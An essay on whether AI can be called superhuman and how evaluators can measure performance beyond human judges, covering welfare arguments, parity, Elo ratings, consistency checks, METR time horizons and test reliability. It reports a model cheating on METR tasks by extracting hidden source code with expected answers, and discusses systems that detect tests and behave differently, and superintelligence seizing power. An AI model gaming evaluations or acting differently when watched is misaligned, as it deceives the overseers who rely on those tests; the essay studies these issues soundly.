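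At a conference in September 2023, Vallor raised this with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". He asked in reply whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. She came away believing they disagreed more about human beings than about machine learning. She also objects to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns "most economically valuable work". That definition excludes activities such as playing with your child, and excluding them is a decision about what matters.

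Her case against the word "superhuman" is weaker than it looks. We speak of superhuman strength without implying superhuman love, so "superhuman at chess" can be a plain description. But she is right that no list of tasks, however long, establishes that a machine is more than human in the sense that Superman is. Her argument also depends partly on a factual claim, that today's systems have no feelings. If a future system felt joy and grief more deeply than people do, it might be superhuman even by her definition.

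### An argument from welfare

Feelings are central to one serious argument that an AI could be worth more than a person. Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The argument is that worth depends on capacity for welfare, and that the AI has a greater capacity for welfare than any human, so it is worth more.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. The right to vote depends on age, but a woman of sixty doesn't have more of it than a woman of thirty. Worth might similarly require some capacity for welfare and then be equal for everyone who has it. To make the argument valid, we have to strengthen the first premise:

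1. The greater a being's capacity for welfare, the more it is worth.
2. This system has a greater capacity for welfare than any human being.
3. Therefore, this system is worth more than any human being.

Observation can't establish the first premise, for the reasons Hume and Harman gave. We can still argue about it by looking at what else it implies. If some people are naturally capable of more happiness than others, the premise implies that they are worth more, and many people will reject it for that reason. The second premise is about what the system is like, so evidence should bear on it.

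Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, give several reasons to expect that something like the second premise could become true. They assume that suitably designed AI could be conscious. A digital mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It might also feel pleasures more intense than ours, because engineers wouldn't have to copy the imbalance between pain and pleasure that evolution produced. Natural selection favored extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure because an animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much.

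"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. In its hypothetical example, the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 times as much life. If energy were scarce, this would be a strong argument for giving it to the digital minds.

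Evidence that many digital minds together outweigh a person wouldn't show that any one of them was worth more than a person. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one digital mind outweighing a human with many doing so collectively. On most views, ten people outweigh one in a rescue, although each is worth the same. Nor does a mind that turns resources into welfare efficiently necessarily have a greater capacity for welfare. Shulman and Bostrom describe a mind whose only wish might be that someone press a certain red button at least once. On some theories of welfare it would be very easy to satisfy, but it is hard to believe that its life could go better than ours. They use a separate term, "super-patient", for a being whose interests count for more because its moral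 status is higher, and they treat the possibility of such beings as more controversial.

#### What we could find out about the system's welfare

To test the second premise, we would have to know whether the system feels anything. Nobody observes another mind's feelings directly. With other people, we rely on their resemblance to us in body, brain and origin. We believe them when they say they are in pain partly because we say such things when we are in pain. An AI trained on human writing was trained on many descriptions of pain, so it might say that it is suffering whether or not it is. Its statement is therefore weak evidence.

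Looking inside the system would help if we had an accepted theory of which physical processes produce consciousness, but there are several rival theories. Shulman and Bostrom note that many of those precise enough to apply to computers would seem to count extremely simple programs as conscious. A measurement that one theory treats as a sign of rich experience may be irrelevant under another. Discoveries about human and animal brains could favour one theory over its rivals, but any conclusion about the machine would then depend on a theory tested mainly on creatures very unlike it.

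Even if a system were conscious, its welfare would be hard to compare with ours. Suppose welfare consists in getting what you want, and we try to measure how strongly the system wants things by watching its choices. It prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. We can represent these preferences by giving A, B and C the values 1, 0.5 and 0, but 1,000, 500 and 0 would predict the same choices. In the standard theory of choice, we can multiply all of an agent's values by any positive number, or add any number to them all, without changing what the agent does. So we can learn from the system's choices how strong its preferences are relative to one another, but not relative to ours.

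We could fix the scale by a rule that gives every agent's preferences equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom point out that such a rule would mostly prevent any being from counting for more because its preferences are stronger, but might also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Choosing the rule is partly a moral decision, so the premise that looked factual includes a value judgement.

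#### If worth rests on something else

Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, which we can exchange for something equivalent, from persons, who have dignity and no equivalent. On a view like his, any being that can reason and govern its own conduct has dignity, and no such being is worth more than another. Observation could still contribute by showing that an AI had those abilities. The AI would then be our equal in worth, and further gains in its happiness or test scores wouldn't raise it above us.

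Many people think they owe more to their own family or country than to strangers. On this view, a human might have a stronger claim on us than an AI with the same inner life, without being worth more from an impartial point of view. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to excuse oppression. They also note that it wouldn't always favour humans, since an AI that has advised us for years may be closer to us than a person on the other side of the world. We can observe who has close ties with whom, but not how much those ties should count.

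People who never settle this may still be able to agree on what to do. Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare should find the split about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might also find it more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, provided that digital minds had made the world enormously richer. That condition is a bold empirical forecast, and the arrangement would also have to last when humans were vastly outnumbered.

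### Neither better, worse nor equal

Ruth Chang thinks that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such things "on a par". If she is right, an AI and a human could be on a par even after people choose a respect in which to compare them.

Suppose some parents spend a year comparing an AI tutor with a human teacher. The tutor knows more and never loses patience, but the teacher understands the child and sets an example. The parents judge that neither is better overall. The tutor then gets an update that makes it slightly better at explaining fractions, and the parents still don't think it is better than the teacher. This suggests that the two were not tied before the update, because a slight improvement should have put the tutor ahead if they had been exactly equal.

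This is the small-improvement argument. Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) sets it out in steps that apply to any two things, A and B, compared in some respect:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B as well. So they are not equally good.

The conclusion is that A is neither better nor worse than B, nor equal to it. This is a stronger claim than saying that the ranking depends on how test scores are weighted, since each choice of weights produced a definite winner or a tie. It is also stronger than saying that A and B lack a common unit. Chang points out that we have no unit for comparing an apple pie with a lifetime's achievement, yet we know which contributes more to a good life.

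One objection is that the parents don't know which teacher is better. Chang answers with a case about taste. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. It seems unlikely that you are missing a fact about which drink tastes better to you. This is convincing for drinks, but less so for the worth of a machine, or for teachers, where the parents may well have overlooked something.

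Another objection is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and nobody concludes that they belong to a third category. *The small improvement argument* (Nicolas Espinoza, 2008) argues that the small improvement argument fails to distinguish things that can't be compared from things whose comparison is indeterminate because "better" is vague.

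Chang also has to show that things on a par are comparable. She asks us to imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in one respect, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. She thinks such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, we can go back up the series one step at a time and conclude that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". We could use similar steps to prove that one grain of sand is a heap, by starting with a million grains and assuming that removing one never stops a heap from being a heap. Chang anticipated this objection and argues that her cases aren't borderline ones, but the dispute continues.

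Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, reject Chang's conclusion. They think the logic of words like "better" and "cleverer" guarantees that, of any two things we can assess in this way, one is at least as good or as clever as the other. Suppose Ann is clever and Bob isn't. It seems to follow that Ann is cleverer than Bob. Bob can't be at least as clever as Ann, because then he would be clever too. But to conclude that Ann is cleverer, we also have to assume that the two are comparable. If comparability could fail, this ordinary inference could fail too. That counts against Chang's view, though someone who found the coffee example compelling might accept this consequence.

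Observation can help show which description fits people's judgements. Researchers can offer people a slightly improved version of one option and see whether they then prefer it. *Hard Choices* cites a 2016 study by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people judge as the argument requires. Such experiments can't show whether those judgements are correct. Even if Chang is right, a tutor that is on a par with a teacher today may not remain so. A slight improvement may leave the parents undecided, but a very large one could make the tutor better than the teacher, just as Mozart is better than Talentlessi.

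## Measuring performance above the best humans

The parents noticed that the AI tutor had improved because they can recognize a good explanation of fractions. They would be poor judges if it taught university physics. Anyone trying to show that a system is superhuman at a task has a similar problem, because if the claim is true, the system is better at the task than the people marking the test.

### When the graders fall behind

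In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim uses an imaginary history of chess testing to explain the problem. In 1970 the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but couldn't compete with grandmasters. Researchers could have measured progress by asking grandmasters to grade each program's moves, and for decades the grades would have ranked the programs roughly correctly. By the late 1990s the method would have stopped working, because the moves grandmasters play aren't always the ones that win. Ten years later all the engines were better than the best humans, and the grades would have been meaningless.

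Testers still use much the same method in medicine. They ask experts to label a set of scans, then count how often an AI's labels match theirs. Suppose each of 100 scans either shows cancer or doesn't, and the experts label 90 correctly.

| System | Scans it gets right | Score against the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the experts, mistakes included | 90 | 100% |
| Is always right | 100 | 90% |
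| Agrees with the experts except on 10 scans that they labelled correctly | 80 | 90% |

The test ranks the copier above the perfect system. It also gives the perfect system the same score as the one in the last row, so a score of 90% is compatible with any true accuracy from 80% to 100%. Adding more scans won't help if the experts still get one in ten wrong.

The test works better if the system's mistakes are independent of the experts'. Then a system that reads 80% of the scans correctly will score 74% on average, one that reads 90% correctly will score 82%, and a perfect one will score 90%. The scores are all too low, but they are in the right order. However, developers often train medical AI on labels that experts wrote, so the system may well learn the experts' mistakes.

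Testers can also re-examine the scans on which the AI and the experts disagree. This is worth doing whenever people can recognise a right answer once it has been pointed out. Manheim worries about cases where they can't. People no longer conclude that a chess engine is wrong when a grandmaster dislikes its move, but most of us would still side with doctors who disliked a treatment recommended by an AI.

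Even with a perfect answer key, a test can't measure ability beyond what its top mark requires. Manheim notes that AI systems get full marks on some of the hardest mathematics and programming contests, as do a few people. A contestant who barely solved the last problem gets the same score as one who could have solved far harder ones. This matters because Manheim uses "superhuman" to mean far better than the top humans, and a test may show that a system has matched them without showing how far ahead it is.

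He concludes that when systems become superhuman in most domains, we won't know it. Whether he is right depends on how many domains let us measure performance without a judge as good as the system, and he accepts that some do.

### Competition

Chess players don't need anyone to grade their moves, because they can play each other. The usual way to turn the results into a measurement is the rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The score that player A can expect against player B is

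E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings, and a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. After each game A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is the score A actually got and K is a constant that controls how fast ratings move. With K at 20, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains 1.8 points for a win but drops 18.2 for a loss. A player whose rating is too high will therefore tend to lose points until the predictions match the results.

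The scale extends beyond the best human. If one engine leads the world champion by 400 points and another leads that engine by 400, the formula predicts that the second engine would score about 0.99 points per game against the champion. Nobody has to understand the engine's moves to make this prediction. Manheim says we know from games between engines that they became wildly better than the best grandmasters only about ten years after Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

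Elo ratings are based on the assumption that one number can predict a player's results against every opponent. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. All three could end up with the same rating, and the formula would then wrongly predict an even match between any two of them. Something like this happens in Go. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that Go programs that are superhuman in ordinary play have lost to simple strategies researchers designed specifically to beat them. A high rating shows how well a system does against the opponents it has met, which may not include one that can exploit its weakness.

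Competition works for games and other activities that someone wins, such as bidding in auctions or attacking and defending a computer network. It works less well for debating, because the audience picks the more persuasive debater, who may not be right. It doesn't work for medicine, because doctors don't play against each other.

### Answers that are easy to check

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Perhaps no one can find the two large primes whose product is a particular 600-digit number, but if a system produces them, a cheap computer can check the answer instantly by multiplying them.

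Formal proofs have the same advantage. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program checks each step. This is the best way to handle a proof that no living mathematician can follow, because people can know it is valid without understanding it, provided they trust the checker. Manheim therefore expects that we will probably notice when AI becomes superhuman at mathematics.

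People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone accidentally assumes that a certain number is both odd and even, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a worthless proof of it. Most questions, such as whether a divorce settlement is fair, also can't be put into a formal language.

Engineers can sometimes use a score with no maximum. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, used this contest to compare AI with people. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that human contributors spend about $2,500 of working time for each 1% improvement. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000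 per run and looked for the budget at which each stopped being better value than a person. That budget ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best model made the training about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise.

These models were not superhuman at the speedrun. If they had been, their times could have shown it, even if nobody understood how they had done it. This method only works for goals that people can express as a number, and a system may improve the number in a way its users didn't want.

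### Waiting for the outcome

Outcomes can expose mistakes in the experts' labels. In Manheim's example, an AI finds a cancer on a scan that looks clear to every human, and the testers mark the AI wrong. A year later the patient has a diagnosable cancer, which suggests that the AI was right. The mistake will be noticed only if somebody goes back and checks, which Manheim thinks is unlikely.

Following up on patients when an AI and experts disagree could provide strong evidence. Suppose experts call 1,000 scans clear and the AI flags 50 of them. Over the next year, 15 of those 50 patients develop cancer, compared with 10 of the other 950. The difference between 30% and about 1% would be hard to explain unless the AI could detect something that the experts couldn't. To show that the AI was better overall, researchers would also have to count the cancers that experts found and the AI missed.

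Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to check. If doctors remove every growth that the AI flags, they may never learn which ones would have become dangerous. In a similar example from Fluri and colleagues, if a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can check a prediction that he would reoffend. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random which predictions to act on, but judges and doctors may have good reasons to refuse.

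Performance is even harder to measure in treatment. Manheim imagines an AI that prescribes medicines human doctors wouldn't, because it knows better. He says we wouldn't be able to tell at all that the AI was right, because the doctors would reject its advice and the patients would never take the medicine. I think this is too pessimistic, since a randomised trial could compare the AI's treatment with the usual one. But an ethics committee would first have to approve a treatment that its own experts believed to be harmful, and it would probably do so only for patients who had run out of other options.

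Outcomes also show only what a system does under the conditions people allow. Manheim considers self-driving cars superhumanly safe already, because they get into fewer accidents. But being safer than the average driver wouldn't make them safer than the best drivers, and serious accidents are so rare that comparing two careful drivers takes an enormous number of miles. Self-driving cars also have to obey the speed limit, so nobody knows whether they could drive safely at speeds no human could manage.

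### Checking a system against itself

Fluri and colleagues wanted to find mistakes without knowing any of the right answers. They looked for sets of questions whose answers have to fit together. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup, for example, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. They stated the general rule as

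P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the system, the x's are the questions, P is a relation between the questions, and Q is a relation that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds. If the system's answers break this rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. The test can sometimes show the minimum size of the error, even when nobody knows the right answer. If a system answers 30% to one wording of a question and 70% to another, at least one of those answers is off by 20 percentage points or more.

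The researchers first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's ratings of each one with the board turned or reflected. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of the positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. They also checked how Leela's estimates changed after its own recommended moves. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but the estimate fell to zero after Black played the move Leela recommended.

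Letting Leela search eight times as many positions reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for inconsistencies instead of choosing positions at random, they found up to nine times as many severe failures.

They then asked two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, about events that hadn't happened yet. The table gives the share of cases in which the inconsistency exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

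| What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, are forecast to do so | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| The probabilities of two events obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are long out of date, so we can't infer anything about current ones from these figures. Another result may be less dated. When the researchers told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failures on the first check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failures on rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. They took this as a small piece of evidence that making a model consistent in one respect doesn't make it consistent in general.

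The method also works in law, where people often disagree about the right decision but can agree that one criminal record is worse than another. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again after altering their records. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse.

Passing these checks doesn't prove that a system is skilled. A forecaster that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question will pass the checks on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule while knowing nothing about the future. Failing them doesn't prove that a system is worse than people either, since Leela fails some and would still beat any grandmaster. Consistency checks can show that a system is sometimes wrong about chess positions, but someone has to play against it to find out whether it is superhuman at chess.

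### How far current tests reach

By late 2026, testers were running into several of these limits at once. Tier 4, the top level of the FrontierMath test from the research institute Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* put the record for that level at 38%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's new flagship model, claimed 98%. A successor can score at most two percentage points higher, however much better it is at mathematics.

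Epoch AI corrected the answer key between those two results. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI fixed 12 of the roughly 50 Tier 4 problems and dropped 7 more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). If all 19 faults had caused the grader to reject the right answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62% on the original version. So the two records aren't directly comparable, and some of the improvement may come from the corrections.

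OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which might make people suspicious of the score. Epoch AI checked for an advantage when it tested GPT-5.4 Pro and found no sign of one. The model solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. A score of 98% may well be more than any single mathematician could manage, since the problems come from many fields. But people wrote these problems and knew the answers, so the test can't show whether a system can solve problems no one else has solved, as a proof of an open problem would.

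Software tests can have faulty answer keys too. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real software projects, and automatic tests decide whether a model has fixed them. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a perfect programmer might score no more than about 84%. A model that had memorised the expected solutions could score higher, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

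#### METR's time horizons

METR tries to measure how difficult a task a model can do, rather than how many questions it gets right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to the human time. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and the model usually finishes much sooner.

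To place a model on this scale, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. In January 2026, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the best models soon solved many of these too. Understanding AI reports that the 95% interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March, METR warned that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, and said that fixing one mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Since May, it has displayed a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

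In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trouble deciding what counted as success. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it usually does, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate rose to 71 hours, and the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because some of the most informative long tasks no longer had any data. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours.

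METR didn't regard any of these numbers as robust. More tasks would narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't settle how to score the tasks on which the model cheated. Scoring them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done them honestly, which nobody knows. If they are scored as successes, the result measures how well the model can get a passing score by any means, which may be useful to someone worried about hacking but not to someone who wants the model to do a programmer's job.

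In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the METR suite only looks exhausted because the 50% success threshold is so low. If testers required 80% or 95%, he says, the existing tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement. He is right that a model that fails half the time isn't reliable. But METR explains that measuring success at 99% would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that a few broken tasks would then affect the result more. A higher threshold would also measure how reliably a model does tasks of a given length, rather than whether it can do harder ones.

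The growth in time horizons is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal percentage growth in horizons also may not mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

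In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

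According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer tasks and some that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are good evidence about models that are worse than the METR staff at designing tests. But the staff did the grading, so Manheim's problem will return if a model ever designs a test whose value they can't see.

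#### From test tasks to real work

METR chose tasks that a computer can mark, and these are only a proxy for real work. It found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program marks it. The software around a model also affects its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model in two setups.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed real research tasks at the company without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

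Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares figures like these with the METR trend. He calculates that, at 80% success, the trend implies horizons 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He had to estimate the METR horizons from a different index of ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The gap is still too large to ignore, so a very long horizon on tidy programming tasks isn't good evidence that a system is superhuman at research.

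### Achievements nobody could recognise

Manheim's argument leads to the question of whether an achievement could be so far above us that no human could recognise it, and whether that idea even makes sense.

People can recognise a successful result without understanding how it was achieved. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, and some of the forced wins take more than 500 moves. Grandmasters can't explain why most of those moves are necessary, but anyone can play them out and see the checkmate. Similarly, patients and their families could see that a drug worked even if no scientist understood how.

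The medicine that doctors refuse to prescribe is a better candidate for an achievement nobody could recognise, since nobody would ever see it work. But we know what we would see if it did, just as Ayer knew what he would look for on the far side of the moon. The achievement would be real but unrecognised, which is coherent, and it would be unrecognisable only while nobody was willing to try the medicine.

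Performance is harder to measure in art. Suppose an AI composes a piece that sounds like static to every human, and the AI rates it above Bach. We could test the piece for hidden structure. If other programs could predict the next second of sound better than chance, it wouldn't be random noise. If they couldn't, it might still have structure, because a well-encrypted message also looks random to anyone without the key. But structure alone wouldn't make it great music, since a railway timetable has structure too. If great music has to move human listeners, this piece isn't great. Someone could reply that it is great because it moves other AI systems. We might be able to observe how they respond, but whether their response makes it great music is a question of value.

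## When the decisive test cannot be run

A medicine that doctors refuse to prescribe stays untested because nobody will run the trial. Other tests would need more subjects or more time than anyone has. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg proposed the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that we can state in scientific language but that science cannot answer.

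### Eight billion mice

Weinberg's main example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 0.15 roentgens, close to the yearly dose regulators accepted for the public, should raise the rate by 0.5%. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to test this at the 95% confidence level, and 195 million even at 60%.

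The numbers are so large because a small effect is hard to distinguish from chance variation. As a rough rule, an effect half the size takes four times as many animals to detect. Even at a dose about 30 times as high, which Weinberg compared to what a woman might receive over all her child-bearing years, the experiment would take about 10 million mice. Researchers would then have to infer the effect on people from the results in mice.

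Regulators had to set a limit anyway. Mossman (2014) writes in *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection* that the American agencies kept assuming that harm is proportional to dose because they thought no other theory was more plausible. Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel (2016) argue in *Epidemiology Without Biology* that the assumption has no empirical foundation and that studies claiming to confirm it neglect discoveries about cells and tissues. Both sides rely on indirect evidence because neither can run the decisive experiment, which would require 8 billion mice.

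Weinberg's other examples differ more than their shared name suggests. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at about one in 10 million per reactor per year, but checking this directly would require running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Nobody builds a full-scale trial version of a project like the Aswan Dam. Social scientists can sometimes predict how large groups will behave on average, but during the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy needed to know what one man, Khrushchev, would do. Weinberg also included choices about which kinds of science deserve support, but these are questions of value, so they don't fit his own definition.

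The mouse experiment is only impractical, and that can change. Weinberg reported that engineers had learned to build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the radiation the old standards allowed, so the argument over the permitted dose mattered much less. He also showed that part of a trans-scientific question may have a scientific answer. Everyone agreed that if all the safety rods in a certain type of reactor failed just as its turbine tripped, there would be a catastrophe unless other safeguards worked, but the experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once. Claims about superintelligence can often be divided in the same way. People can agree fairly easily on what a hostile system could do if it controlled every power station, but much less easily on whether a system would be hostile or get that control.

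### How much a clean record proves

Statisticians have a short rule for working out how much a run of successes proves. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds on the next. The chance that n trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. To get an upper limit on p, we look for the failure rate at which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

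(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, we would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Suppose a company wants to show that its AI agent deletes a customer's records without permission in fewer than one task in a million. It needs 3 million tasks without a deletion. If there is one deletion, it needs about 4.7 million tasks in total, with no second deletion. If customers then give the agent a billion tasks a year, a rate of one in a million would still mean about a thousand deletions a year.

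The 95% is not the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what we believed before the test. Someone who started out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely could conclude that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, but should give only about even odds that the agent will get through another 3 million tasks without a failure.

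The company might reach 3 million trials by writing 1,000 tasks and running 3,000 slight variations of each. If the agent treats all the variations of a task alike, the company has only 1,000 independent trials, and the limit is 3 in 1,000.

The rule also requires the test tasks to come from the same mix as customers' tasks. Suppose the agent always deletes the records when a task involves a file in an obsolete format. One customer task in 10,000 involves such a file, but none of the tests do. The company would never see a deletion, however many tests it ran, but its customers would. With a superintelligence, the most important trials are those in which it could actually seize power. Testers can't safely include any of these, which is partly why some people say that humanity will get only one try.

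### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced numbers like these long before there were AI agents to test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. The requirement didn't apply to software faults, an exemption they thought unreasonable. The figure isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, showing that software meets it would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer.

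Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as a program improves. In tests of one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was about 22 times the average time expected before the next failure. After 130 failures, it was about 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so testers spend longer finding each remaining fault and gain less from removing it. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

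Repairing a program can also introduce a new fault, so a record of running without failures before the repair may not apply to the new version. The same is true when developers retrain an AI model. Testers can't safely assume that a program will work on inputs between the ones they tested, either. A program that handles the inputs 10 and 20 correctly may still crash on 15, whereas a bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes will almost certainly hold 15.

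In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But testers then have to ask whether the simulation is accurate and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that others had wrongly credited them with proposing a fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much reliability testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can feasibly collect.

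Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did similar calculations for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. There were then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in America. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

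Injuries are much more common than deaths, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so a company would need only about 4 million injury-free miles to show that its cars cause no more injuries than human drivers. This is useful as long as injuries are a good proxy for deaths. A car that avoids minor collisions but occasionally fails to see a lorry at high speed would do well on injuries but badly on deaths, which people care about most.

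### Tests that the system recognises

A machine that can detect when it is being tested may perform differently during the test than in ordinary use. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted some diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More official tests would not have revealed this, because the software would have turned the controls fully on each time.

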